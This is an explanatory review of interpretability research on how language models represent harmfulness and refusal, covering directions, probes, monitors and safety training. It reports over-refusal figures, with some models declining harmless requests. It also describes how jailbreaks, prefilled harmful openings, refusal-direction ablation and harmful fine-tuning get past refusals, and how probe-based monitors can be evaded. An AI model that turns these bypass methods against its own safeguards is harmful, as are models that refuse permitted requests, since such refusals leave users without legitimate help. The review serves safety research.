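A difference in means gives one direction for everything that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Yeo and colleagues tried to divide it into parts, using sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They searched separately for features that influence refusal in each of seven categories of harm, such as fraud and physical harm. They put the features that appeared in all seven categories in a refusal set (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama). They put the others, which were more specific to particular harms, in a harm set.

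Refusal features peak on the final chat tokens, while harm features often activate on specific earlier words. For example, a feature for risky behaviour activates on "overdosing". Suppressing the harm features weakens the refusal features, and it lowered the probability that the answer would begin with "I" by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama. Suppressing random features lowered it by 0.06 and 0.04. This suggests that the model first represents a particular harm and then activates a more general refusal signal.

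Harm and refusal features are only partly separated by position. In Gemma, successful jailbreaks also weakened the harm features, mostly on the final chat tokens. Harm features are therefore active in the template too, and may influence refusal there directly. Yeo and colleagues suggest that refusal features are concentrated on the chat tokens because developers fine-tune these models with the chat template in place, but they did not test this explanation.

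In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) worked backwards from the refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B. They took the direction from the final prompt token at layer 15 and measured how strongly the state there pointed along it. They then computed the gradient of this measurement with respect to the states at layer 5, which shows what small changes at layer 5 would most increase the refusal signal at layer 15. They looked for sparse autoencoder features that pointed in the same direction as the gradient.

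The researchers used three borderline requests that the model normally answers. One of the strongest features concerned infectious disease for a question about running a lab experiment on a new bacterium, and scams for a question about getting a client to pay. Adding either feature to the prompt's states at layer 5 made the model refuse for a reason that matched the feature. It declined to help with "a potentially dangerous pathogen" in the first case and with scamming people in the second. Adding the refusal direction produced more generic refusals.

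The refusal signal at the final prompt token can therefore depend on how the model interprets the request ten layers earlier. The experiment does not show which tokens carry that interpretation, because Lee and colleagues summed the gradients over all prompt tokens and added the features across the prompt. They also chose layer 5 arbitrarily and wrote the three prompts by hand. Still, the layers fit a wider pattern reported in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), in which refusal directions from the end of the instruction typically appear in the middle layers and rarely in the early ones.

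### Does the model decide in the template?

Leong and colleagues show by patching that the final token gets information about harm from the template tokens. They conclude that the core computation behind refusal happens mainly in heads that process information from the template. The results don't establish this, because the template tokens might have copied the information from the instruction instead of computing it themselves.

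The reason is the timing of the patch. Leong and colleagues describe their measurement as a pass in which the last template token is the input and earlier tokens contribute through their value vectors. By then the template tokens have gathered information from the harmful instruction, and patching the instruction's value vectors doesn't remove it from them. The instruction could therefore have little effect in this test even if the model had detected the harm at the instruction's tokens, as with position A in the earlier worked example.

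Two accounts fit the main result. On the first, instruction tokens compute that the request is harmful, and template tokens pass the signal on. On the second, template tokens gather the content of the request and work out there that it is harmful. This table compares what each account predicts:

| Experiment | Instruction computes harm, template passes it on | Template computes harm |
|---|---|---|
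| Patch what the final token fetches from the template | refusal weakens | refusal weakens |
| Patch what the final token fetches from the instruction | little effect | little effect |
| Replace the MLP outputs at template tokens with those from a harmless request | refusal mostly survives | refusal weakens |
| Look for a harm signal at the last instruction token, before it appears in the template | present | absent |

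Leong and colleagues ran the first two experiments, and both accounts predict their results. The third would target computation within the template, much as Geva and colleagues did for factual knowledge. The fourth leads to the harmfulness direction, which researchers measure at the last instruction token.

Other evidence suggests that at least part of the signal comes from earlier tokens and passes through the template. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) patched states between 40 pairs of malicious and harmless prompts. Patching had a strong effect at the harmful word from the early layers on. The effect peaked in the intermediate layers at the tokens immediately after that word, such as a question mark, and weakened towards the end of the prompt. If all the important computation happened in the template, the peak should have been at later tokens.

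When a researcher replaces "bomb" with "cake" in that experiment, the patched states differ in topic as well as in harmfulness. A large effect at the question mark shows that information necessary for refusal is present there at that layer. That information could be a finished judgement that the request is harmful, or only the fact that the request is about a bomb.

A small case study by Leong and colleagues is consistent with this. They added a quotation mark to the end of a request about making a bomb and to its harmless counterpart about a cake, then repeated the position-by-position patching in Gemma 2 2B. The quotation mark had a large effect in the middle layers, much like a template token, even though it is not part of the template. The researchers suggest that models tend to store information on tokens that carry little meaning of their own, and that such a token at the end of a prompt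 extends the template region.

Template states also carry information about more than harm. In one test, Leong and colleagues replaced the template states of a harmful request with those from a harmless one, and the answer opened with "A simple math problem!" before returning to the original subject. They think the phrase leaked from the harmless request. Their harmless prompts matched the harmful ones in length but not in topic, so each patch changed the task as well as the harmfulness, and the change of task may explain some of the effect on refusal.

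An earlier result seems to conflict with the patching results. Arditi and colleagues found that the eight attention heads in Qwen 1.8B that contribute most to the refusal direction at the final prompt token normally attend to the instruction. When they appended an adversarial suffix, which is text optimised to prevent refusal, the heads attended to the suffix instead and contributed much less to refusal. In this model, the final token appears to get at least some of its refusal signal directly from the instruction.

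The two studies may both be right. They examined different models and chose heads by different criteria. One measured where the heads attend, and the other measured how their attention changes between harmless and harmful prompts. A head can shift some attention to the template and still attend mostly to the instruction. The route through the template may also matter more in some models than in others.

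Together, the experiments are most consistent with a process spread over several positions. Harmful words affect nearby states in the early and middle layers, and a more general refusal signal then becomes strong at the template tokens. The final token gets much of this signal from them. The step from recognizing harm to refusing may well happen in the template, as the feature results suggest, but recognition of harm probably begins earlier.

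### What changes without a causal mask

A simple explanation for the template's role is that the causal mask leaves few other prompt positions that can draw on the whole request. If this is why researchers find refusal there, they should be able to find it elsewhere in a model without the mask.

Masked diffusion language models make such a test possible. They begin with an answer made up entirely of mask tokens and fill it in over a series of denoising steps. Every token can attend to every other, so the template tokens before the instruction can hold information about it. Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, computed refusal directions at template tokens on both sides of the instruction in three such models. They ablated the best direction from each side at every layer, position and denoising step, and tested the models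 on 100 harmful requests:

| Model | Measure | No steering | Direction from before the instruction | Direction from after the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | refusals | 97% | 4% | 0% |
| LLaDA 8B | answers rated safe | 99% | 19% | 16% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | refusals | 98% | 6% | 7% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | answers rated safe | 100% | 20% | 19% |
| MMaDA 8B | refusals | 26% | 12% | 16% |
| MMaDA 8B | answers rated safe | 50% | 25% | 31% |

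Directions from before the instruction worked about as well as those from after it. With 100 requests, each safety rating has a margin of error of several percentage points, so most of these differences could be chance. In ordinary chat models, the same opening tokens yield no direction because they cannot attend to the instruction that follows them.

The attention mask may not explain everything about the template. On the validation prompts, the best single position came after the instruction in all three diffusion models. When Shnaidman and colleagues repeated the search on LLaDA 8B with Chinese prompts, the strongest directions came from around the fourth-to-last token, which is the second half of the word "assistant". Nothing in the attention mask favours that position. Fine-tuning might have given these tokens a special role, or the search might have picked a slightly better candidate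 by chance.

Shnaidman and colleagues also computed directions only at template tokens, not at the words of the request, so their comparison cannot show whether template tokens are a better source than ordinary ones. In LLaDA 8B, restricting the ablation to the prompt tokens kept most of its effect, while restricting it to the answer tokens had almost no effect. This suggests that the direction matters at the prompt tokens, but it does not show which ones.

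Diffusion models process an answer over a sequence of denoising steps, and ablating the refusal direction in the first few steps had far more effect than ablating it in the last few. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) likewise limits its safety intervention to the first eight denoising steps in LLaDA and a similar model, Dream, and to the first eight positions of the answer. That intervention acts on the answer's opening words, whereas Shnaidman and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction from the answer tokens alone did little. A refusal may begin to form in the model's states at the prompt tokens and still be changeable while the model fills in those first words.

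## Harmfulness and the last token of the instruction

Most of the template experiments compare harmful requests that a model refuses with harmless requests that it answers, so they cannot separate recognising harm from deciding to refuse. Here, a model recognises harm if its internal states reflect whether answering a request could hurt someone, and it decides to refuse if its states push it towards declining. Harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses help to tell the two apart.

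Chat models answer some harmful prompts and refuse some harmless ones. In *LLM-VA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on prompts they had selected because models mishandled them. Mistral 7B answered 81% of the harmful prompts and refused 29% of the harmless ones. Llama 3.1 8B answered only 7% of the harmful prompts but refused 53% of the harmless ones.

In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Jiachen Zhao and colleagues (2025) used such mistakes to study what a model represents at two token positions. They conclude that the last instruction token mainly carries harmfulness and the final prompt token mainly carries refusal.

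### Where the mishandled requests fall

The researchers used plain requests without any jailbreak wording and proceeded in three steps:

1. Sort the requests into four groups: refused harmful, accepted harmless, accepted harmful and refused harmless.
2. At each of the two positions, in every layer, find the centre of the states for the two groups that the model handled correctly (refused harmful and accepted harmless).
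3. Check which centre each mishandled request is closer to.

With cosine similarity as the measure of closeness, the score for a state *x* is:

*s* = cos(*x*, centre of refused harmful) − cos(*x*, centre of accepted harmless)

A positive score puts the request with the refused harmful ones. The correctly handled requests cannot show what the two clusters represent, because they differ in both harmfulness and refusal. The mishandled requests can, since each resembles one cluster in harmfulness and the other in the model's response:

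| Mishandled request | Closer centre if states track harm | Closer centre if states track refusal | Result at the last instruction token | Result at the final prompt token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, accepted | refused harmful | accepted harmless | refused harmful | accepted harmless |
| Harmless, refused | accepted harmless | refused harmful | accepted harmless | refused harmful |

The pattern reverses within a few tokens. To find where, Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison at the last three instruction tokens and every post-instruction token, averaging the scores over the middle layers. Only at the last instruction token did both kinds of mishandled request fall on the side that matched their harmfulness in every model. Earlier tokens may come before the decisive part of a request, and the refusal signal may already be strong at the post-instruction tokens.

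A position could fail this check and still contain information about harm, because the score compares whole states. A large refusal signal can outweigh a smaller harm signal that a probe could still detect.

Zhao and colleagues also raise an objection to their own reading of the final prompt token. A model might accept a harmful request because it misclassified it as harmless. Its state at that token would then be close to the harmless centre even if the token represented only harm. The result at the last instruction token makes a complete misclassification less likely, but the classification could still change over the next few tokens. Clustering cannot rule this out, so the researchers turned to steering.

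### Harm signals during jailbreaks

Zhao and colleagues also computed these scores for jailbreak prompts, which they grouped into adversarial suffixes, persuasion and prompting templates. The scores were negative overall at the final prompt token, as they are for requests the model accepts, but remained high for some jailbreaks at the last instruction token. Those jailbreaks seem to weaken the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal strong.

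This result has limited generality because the last instruction token of a jailbreak is the end of whatever the attacker wrote. With an adversarial suffix, that token is the end of the suffix, several tokens after the harmful request. A low score there could mean that the model missed the harm, or that it represented the harm at an earlier token.

The effect of a jailbreak also varies between models, even those trained on the same data. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to models from 75 pre-training runs and measured how often each model failed to refuse each jailbreak prompt. These rates had a correlation of 0.98 between models from the same pre-training run and 0.81 between models that shared only their pre-training data. A jailbreak that leaves the harm signal intact in one model may therefore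 not do so in another.

### Steering and the reply inversion task

The harmfulness direction is the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests at the last instruction token. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1, but adding either direction to harmless requests made Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 refuse them.

We would expect this if recognising harm leads to refusal, but it means we cannot tell the directions apart by refusal rate. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed the reply inversion task, in which recognising harm should lead to an affirmative answer. The prompt describes what a user wants to do, asks "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and tells the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise.

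The researchers' presentation illustrates the task with a request to make a cake and a request to make a bomb:

| Request | Answer without steering | Change to the states | Answer with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | add the harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Make a cake | No | add the refusal direction | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | subtract the harmfulness direction | No |
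| Make a bomb | Certainly | add the refusal direction | No |

The second row is weak evidence by itself, because a direction with no effect would also leave the answer at "No". The last row is more informative because adding the refusal direction to the bomb request changed the answer to "No", whereas a direction that represented harm should have reinforced "Certainly".

The harmfulness direction changed the answer about the cake to "Certainly". The simplest explanation is that the direction changes whether the model treats the request as harmful, and the model then uses this information as the prompt requires. A general push towards agreement is unlikely, since adding the direction to ordinary requests makes models refuse.

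### Does "No" count as a refusal?

In an online discussion of the work, a commenter named jamies questioned the word "refusal". The refusal rate counts stock phrases such as "Sorry" in the steering experiment, but it counts the answer "No" in the reply inversion task. A model that says "No" has answered the question rather than refused to answer it. The commenter argued that the refusal direction had therefore failed to produce a real refusal, which might undermine the claim that this direction controls refusal.

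The researchers confirmed that the rate in this task is the share of "No" answers. They replied that the name "refusal direction" describes the direction's effect, which is to make the model produce words with a refusing meaning. The context determines which words. This effect may be shallower than a decision to decline. The commenter asked what would happen without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", and the researchers expected that the model would sometimes decline and sometimes answer with something like "No".

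The task supports the claim that the harmfulness direction affects the model's assessment of harm, but it leaves open whether the refusal direction represents a decision to decline or a preference for certain words. A better test would use neutral answer words, such as "blue" if the request could cause harm and "green" otherwise. The harmfulness direction should still change the answer. The refusal direction should have little effect if it only favours negative words, but it should stop the model from answering at all if it represents declining.

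Later work also suggests that steering can change the wording of a refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) added a difference in means between harmful and normal prompts to layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B while the model responded to prompts about itself. The frequency of words related to content safety rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. With random directions, it stayed between 1.13 and 2.16. Counting such words is therefore not a reliable way to tell whether a direction makes a model more likely to refuse or only changes the wording of its explanations.

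### Latent Guard

If the harm signal persists through some jailbreaks, a monitor could detect it even when the model complies. Zhao and colleagues built such a monitor, called Latent Guard, which classifies a request as harmful or harmless by the cluster that the model's internal state falls into. It uses states that the model already computes, so it needs no second model.

Persuasion jailbreaks present a harmful request as part of a persuasive argument. On these prompts against Qwen2, Latent Guard classified 75% correctly, while Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta fine-tuned to detect unsafe content, classified 17.8% correctly. Across the other attacks, Latent Guard was competitive with Llama Guard 3 and sometimes better.

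Every jailbreak prompt in this test is harmful, so accuracy is the share of prompts that a detector flags, and a detector that flagged everything would score 100%. Such a detector would fail on the harmless requests that the models had refused, where Latent Guard also did particularly well. Latent Guard still missed a quarter of the persuasion prompts, and the attackers had designed the jailbreaks to get past the models' refusals, not past Latent Guard. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) points out that attacks optimised against defences of this kind can get around them.

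### What harmful fine-tuning leaves in place

Someone with access to a model's weights can train it to accept harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues did this and found that the harm signal remained largely unchanged even though the models now complied. A monitor that reads this signal could therefore keep working after the model stops refusing.

*How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, by Zhou, Yu and colleagues, offers a possible explanation. They found that models learn ethical concepts during pre-training, before any safety training. Fine-tuning that reverses refusals may change what a model does with this knowledge without changing the knowledge itself.

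According to the researchers' project page, harmful fine-tuning also had little effect on the refusal signal at the final prompt token, although it reversed the models' behaviour. If so, a state can remain in the refusal cluster after the model stops refusing, and the clusters track refusal only while later computation responds to them in the usual way.

### Different concepts or different positions?

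The usual method computes the harmfulness and refusal directions from the same two sets of prompts, changing only the token position. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap between the directions to a difference between concepts, but the model may instead represent a single concept differently at different tokens.

The final prompt token is the same in every prompt, so the subtraction removes whatever that token contributes by itself. The last instruction token varies, so its own contribution may remain. If most harmful prompts in a dataset end in a word and most harmless ones end in a full stop, the harmfulness direction will include the difference between words and full stops. Accepted and refused harmful requests could also cluster together at the last instruction token if they came from the same dataset and ended in the same way, even if the model represented neither as harmful.

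The low cosine similarity does not settle the question. A cosine of 0.1 is low, but it is well above the 0.016 (1/√4096) or so that is typical of two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama 2 7B. It also needs to be compared with the cosine for an unrelated concept, such as whether a request is in English or French. If the English–French directions at the two positions also had a cosine of about 0.1, the low value would be an ordinary effect of changing position. Depth also matters, since *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B separate mainly in the late layers.

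A researcher could separate the two explanations by computing a harm direction and a refusal direction at each position. This takes all four groups of requests. Writing *μ* for the mean state of a group at one position and layer, H or S for harmful or safe, and R or A for refused or accepted:

harm difference = ½ [(*μ*_HR − *μ*_SR) + (*μ*_HA − *μ*_SA)]

refusal difference = ½ [(*μ*_HR − *μ*_HA) + (*μ*_SR − *μ*_SA)]

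The harm difference compares harmful and safe requests that received the same response. The refusal difference compares refused and accepted requests that are equally harmful or safe. They add up to *μ*_HR − *μ*_SA, the ordinary difference in means between refused harmful requests and accepted safe ones.

Suppose the mean states at one position are (4, 3) for refused harmful requests, (4, 1) for accepted harmful ones, (1, 3) for refused safe ones and (1, 1) for accepted safe ones. The ordinary difference, refused harmful minus accepted safe, is (3, 2), which mixes harmfulness with refusal. The harm difference compares harmful and safe requests that got the same response, and is (3, 0). The refusal difference compares refused and accepted requests that are equally harmful, and is (0, 2).

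If the concepts differ, the harm direction at the last instruction token should resemble the harm direction at the final prompt token more than it resembles the refusal direction at its own position. If position explains the difference, the two directions at the same token should resemble each other, and each should change from one token to the next. Every prompt would have to end with the same token, and the four groups would need to cover similar topics. The reply inversion task could then test all four directions.

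### Judgement and answer vectors in LLM-VA

Zhang and colleagues ran part of this control. At each layer, they fitted two classifiers to the same outputs, one to separate benign from toxic requests and the other to separate answered from refused ones. Both were linear support vector machines, which place the boundary between two groups where the margin is widest. In all 12 models, the benign and answer vectors from these classifiers were nearly perpendicular across the layers.

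Both vectors come from the same states, so token position cannot explain the angle between them. The result therefore supports the view that the concepts differ. However, Zhang and colleagues do not specify the token position, so the result is not evidence that the last instruction token has a special role.

The angle also depends on the choice of prompts. If a model handles every request correctly, the labels "benign" and "answered" apply to the same prompts, and both classifiers learn the same boundary. The vectors can differ only when the model mishandles some of the prompts. Zhang and colleagues took their harmless examples from a dataset for measuring over-refusal, where such mistakes are common.

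Zhao and colleagues infer that models judge safety and decide whether to answer through independent processes. The angle between the two directions is not enough to show this. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) shows that intervening on one of two perpendicular directions can still affect the other. Zhao and colleagues' own steering results are also hard to reconcile with independence, since adding the harmfulness direction makes models refuse. One signal can feed into another even if the two are separate.

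Zhang and colleagues then strengthened the connection by editing the models' weights so that the signal along the answer vector followed the signal along the benign vector. On held-out prompts of the kind models had mishandled, the average F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.77. The score rises when a model answers benign requests and falls when it answers toxic ones.

Results on other datasets were mixed. In Mistral 7B, the edit cut the success rate of the harmful requests in AdvBench from 54% to 27%, but raised refusals of the harmless requests in OR-Bench from 7% to 37%. Because the edit makes answers depend more on the model's judgement of safety, errors in that judgement also affect the answers more.

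### How harmfulness directions develop in Olmo

Olmo 3 7B is useful for studying where these signals come from because its developers released checkpoints from throughout its training. Researchers computed harmfulness directions at 39 checkpoints for seven categories of harm, including violence and privacy violations. They used AUROC to measure how well each direction separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, and chance is 0.5.

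The scores were already around 0.9 near the start of training, when the model had learned almost nothing. The directions must have relied on differences in wording that remain detectable even after random processing. When the researchers rewrote the test prompts with different vocabulary, early scores in some categories fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. They also tried harmless prompts that copied the structure of harmful ones and replaced only the harmful content. On these, the untrained model scored close to chance, and scores rose more steadily during training.

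Good separation at the last instruction token is weak evidence that a model recognises harm unless the harmless prompts closely match the harmful ones. This problem affects Zhao and colleagues' clustering results less if the harmless requests that models refused contained alarming words, as such requests often do. A direction based on those words would have grouped these requests with the harmful ones.

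The Olmo directions for different kinds of harm never merged into one, and the direction for privacy violations stayed furthest from the general harm direction. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that harmfulness directions vary more between risk categories than refusal directions do. This is further evidence that harmfulness and refusal are separate concepts, although harmfulness directions may also vary more because they are read at the last instruction token, which is closer to the words that distinguish the categories.

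The researchers then used directions from different checkpoints to steer the finished Olmo model, which refused about 31% of a mixed set of harmful and harmless questions. The earliest directions mostly made its text incoherent. Directions from later in pre-training had modest effects, and even small amounts of those from after instruction training could raise refusals sharply. So a usable harm direction exists before the model learns to refuse, and later training changes that direction and makes refusal far more sensitive to it.

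Adding the harmfulness direction raised the refusal rate to nearly 100% in some cases, but subtracting it lowered the rate only modestly. Harmfulness may be one of several inputs to refusal. Increasing it would then be enough to cause a refusal, but removing it would leave the other inputs in place. The subtraction may also have missed harm information that the model stores along other directions.

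### What robustness training changes

Training a model to resist jailbreaks could improve its recognition of harm or just make it refuse more. In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked Mistral 7B during R2D2, a training method that keeps generating new adversarial suffixes against the model and trains it to refuse them. After 50 and 100 steps, none of the suffixes in a fixed test set worked. But the model also refused every safe prompt in XSTest, all harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so its resistance to the suffixes doesn't show that it had become better at recognising harm.

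By step 500, the model refused 23% of the safe prompts, and the fixed attacks succeeded 25% of the time. New suffixes generated against this version succeeded 61% of the time.

The direction that best controlled refusal also moved from a late layer to an early one after step 100. Ordinary fine-tuning moved it too, yet 58% of the fixed attacks still succeeded at step 500, so a change of layer alone doesn't make a model robust. Lan and colleagues searched only the last five tokens of the prompt, and they caution that their direction may mix harmfulness with refusal. Their results therefore cannot show whether the harm signal at the last instruction token moved as well.

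Training can also make a model's safety less dependent on the usual refusal direction. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* fine-tuned two models using harmfulness probes that were updated throughout training. Removing the refusal directions afterwards changed the harmfulness of their answers by between −0.03 and +0.07 on the 0-to-1 StrongREJECT scale. The same procedure raised the standard Llama 3 8B chat model's score from 0.09 to 0.76. The fine-tuned models may have learned to avoid harmful content without relying on a refusal signal, or they may still refuse using directions that the procedure did not find.

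## Signals in the answer and in the reasoning

The model computes the first word of its answer from the state at the final prompt token, and each later word from the state at the token before it, which can draw on the request and on everything written so far. Signs of harm may appear at the answer positions even if a jailbreak leaves few at the prompt positions. Researchers have looked for these signs at ordinary answer tokens, at template tokens that they insert into an unfinished answer, and in the reasoning that some models write before they answer.

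### Safety training and the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. They took 330 harmful requests, paired each with a harmful answer, and compared the next-word predictions of a chat model with those of the base model it was trained from. At answer token *k*, the difference between the two is a KL divergence:

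KL at *k* = Σ_w *P*_chat(*w*) · log(*P*_chat(*w*) / *P*_base(*w*))

The sum runs over every word *w* in the vocabulary, and both models receive the request and the first *k* − 1 tokens of the harmful answer. Suppose only two words are possible. If the chat model gives "I" a probability of 90% and "Here" 10%, and the base model gives the reverse, the divergence is about 1.76. If the two models give the same probabilities, the divergence is 0. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have.

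Starting an answer with a refusal is often enough to keep the rest of it safe, even in a model with no safety training. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of test requests. Forcing its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the rate to 2.1%. In Gemma, the same words reduced it from 85.4% to 1.0%. Safety training can therefore pass ordinary tests by doing little more than making these openings likely. It also gives a model few chances to learn how to recover from a harmful start. People don't write training examples that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, and a model that already opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful start to learn from.

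Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. Someone who can write the first words of the answer can exploit it. As the number of harmful tokens already in the answer grew, the rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50%.

These results describe the model's predictions, but a state can hold a strong harm signal that barely affects the next word. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) found that in small models, the harm signal at the end of the prompt is equally strong for requests the model refuses and requests that such an attack makes it answer. It also found that refusal in these models is settled early in the answer.

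### Inserting an assistant header into the answer

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested whether a model still represents harm hundreds of tokens into a harmful answer. They paused the answer partway through, copied the conversation, and ended the copy with the assistant header, the tokens that normally start an assistant turn. They then applied a linear probe to the hidden state at one of the header tokens. The original answer could continue unaffected because the header was added only to the copy.

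For comparison, the researchers trained another probe at the same depth on the last token the model had generated. Both probes classified answers as harmful or benign. They cut the answers to 500 tokens and sampled a state every 25 tokens, which gave 600,000 training and 60,000 validation examples.

The header probes reached over 99.5% validation accuracy and did better than the last-token probes in every model family tested, including Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. In Llama 3.1 8B, the word "assistant" often worked best, sometimes better than the end of the full header. Other special tokens from the header, and even the word "assistant" alone, also gave a much clearer signal than an inserted newline.

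The header's role in the chat format seems to contribute to its advantage. Some of the advantage could come simply from using the same token every time, since the last generated token can be any word and its identity adds variation that a probe has to ignore. But a newline is always the same too, and it did much worse than the header tokens. Zhang and colleagues suggest that safety training, in which refusals follow the header, has taught models to gather evidence of harm there.

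The 99.5% figure may overstate how well the probes recognise harm. All the harmful training answers came from a single GPT model that the researchers had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, while the benign ones came from two public collections. A probe could therefore partly separate the classes by writing style, since a token that summarises the preceding text would also summarise its style. Style can't be the whole explanation, because the same probes also caught harmful answers that Gemma 2 9B and Llama 2 7B wrote themselves after jailbreaks. Catching these answers reduced the average success rate of four attacks on Gemma from over 50% to 2%. The Gemma probe raised false alarms on only 0.4% of the safe prompts in XSTest.

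The experiment also doesn't show when the model classifies the answer as harmful. The states at earlier tokens must contain enough information to produce the signal at the header token, but the model might complete that classification only at the header. A small case study in Gemma 2 is consistent with this. Features associated with refusal were almost inactive throughout a harmful answer and became active at the inserted header, especially at the word "model".

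To find out whether the signal affects behaviour, the researchers left the header in place and let the model continue. The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B refused, or a probe stopped it, when 500 harmful tokens were already in the answer:

| Defence | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Training the model to refuse partway through an answer | 58.1% | 56.0% | 47.0% | 61.3% |
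| Inserting the header and letting the model continue | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Probing the inserted header | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

The four columns are sets of harmful requests. Without a defence, many models' refusal rates fell from nearly 100% to below 10% after 25 harmful tokens. Training a model to recover partway through an answer helped at first but became less effective further into the answer. The probe remained near 100% up to 2,500 tokens.

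The gap between the last two rows shows that the harm signal can be readable at the header without causing a refusal. The gap was larger in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, where inserting the header worked less well but the probe still detected nearly all the harmful answers.

### Harm and refusal directions in the answer

Chua and colleagues looked for the harm signal at ordinary answer tokens instead, using four directions in Llama 3.1 8B. Two came from the prompt: a harmfulness direction from the last instruction token and a refusal direction from a post-instruction token. For the other two, they averaged the states over the first 32 tokens of three kinds of answer: benign answers to safe requests (*B*), harmful answers to harmful requests (*H*) and refusals of harmful requests (*R*). They obtained the harmful answers by ablating the refusal direction. The answer-side directions,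 before scaling to length 1, are:

harm direction = *H* − *B*

refusal direction = *R* − *H*

At layer 12, the four directions (harm and refusal, each read in the prompt and in the answer) overlap considerably. At layer 27, the prompt and answer directions for the same concept are still similar, but the harm direction at one position is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction at the other. This supports the view that harmfulness and refusal are different concepts in Llama, and that the difference isn't only a result of reading them at different tokens.

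The results from Qwen 2.5 7B give less support. At layer 27, the harm directions in the prompt and the answer have a cosine similarity of 0.31, and the refusal directions in the prompt and the answer have one of 0.30. The harm and refusal directions within the answer have a cosine similarity of 0.69, so directions in this model are more similar when they share a position than when they share a concept. At layer 12, the corresponding values are 0.19, 0.10 and 0.42. In Llama, the harm and refusal directions within the answer have a cosine similarity of 0.45 at layer 12 and 0.27 at layer 27.

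#### Jailbreaks in the prompt and the answer

The researchers then measured successful jailbreaks along these directions. They chose three kinds that work in different ways, and in Llama each left a different pattern at layer 27:

| Kind of jailbreak | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Signals in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to play a persona | strong | suppressed | both strong |
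| Rewording the request (PAIR) | below that of benign prompts | active | both strong |
| Hiding the request in code | close to benign | close to benign | both moderate |

For reworded and code-based requests, the harm signal is missing from the prompt but appears in the answer. Chua and colleagues conclude that a model can detect harmful content while writing it, even if it didn't detect harm in the request. They also argue that jailbreaks succeed by suppressing the refusal direction in the prompt, before the answer begins. But the reworded requests succeeded even though this direction was active, which complicates the explanation. Either the model can comply despite a strong refusal signal, or the direction measures something other than refusal on these prompts.

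#### The choice of token

The return of the signal also depends on how the researchers measured it in the answer. They plotted each kind of prompt at its own peak token, reasoning that different attacks express harm and refusal at different points. Taking a peak raises every score, because the highest of many noisy values is usually above their average. This probably doesn't create the whole effect, since the researchers treated benign answers the same way and averaging over many prompts reduces the noise. But a peak shows only that the signal is strong somewhere in the answer, not that it is present throughout or that, as the researchers suggest, it arrives too late to prevent a harmful answer.

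For the code-based attack, even the sign of the refusal signal in Llama's answers depends on the analysis. The signal is moderately positive at its peak token in layer 27, but a separate analysis of mean cosine similarities finds it negative from layer 24 onward. The two analyses may differ in more than the choice of token.

#### What the answer-side refusal direction measures

*H* is added in one answer-side direction and subtracted in the other, which by itself lowers their cosine. If the three averages were equally far apart, the cosine would be −0.5, so the positive values in Llama and Qwen need an explanation.

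If *B* = (0, 0), *H* = (2, 0) and *R* = (3, 3), the harm direction is (1, 0) and the refusal direction is (1, 3) before scaling. Their cosine is 0.32, close to Llama's value at layer 27. Along the harm direction, harmful answers score 2 and refusals score 3. Refusals score higher than harmful answers on this direction whenever the cosine is positive.

The direction therefore must measure something besides how harmful the answer's text is. It may partly measure whether the request was harmful, because the refusals and the harmful answers both follow harmful requests. Answer tokens can attend to the request, so the returning signal could come from the request rather than from the model's own words. A researcher could test this by placing the same harmful text after a harmless request.

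The refusal direction has a related problem. In the example, benign answers score 0 along it, harmful answers with no sign of refusal score 0.63, and refusals score 3.79. If the researchers measured the jailbroken answers relative to benign text, a positive refusal score doesn't show that the model was inclined to refuse unless the score approaches that of real refusals.

#### Training at either position

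The researchers also fine-tuned models so that the harm and refusal signals became active together on harmful requests, a method they call HARC. They applied it at the prompt, in the answer, or at both. The attack score below averages three kinds of jailbreak on a scale from 0 to 1, and over-refusal is the rate at which the model refuses safe XSTest prompts:

| Training | Llama: attack score | Llama: over-refusal | Qwen: attack score | Qwen: over-refusal |
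|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 0.109 | 0.631 | 0.091 |
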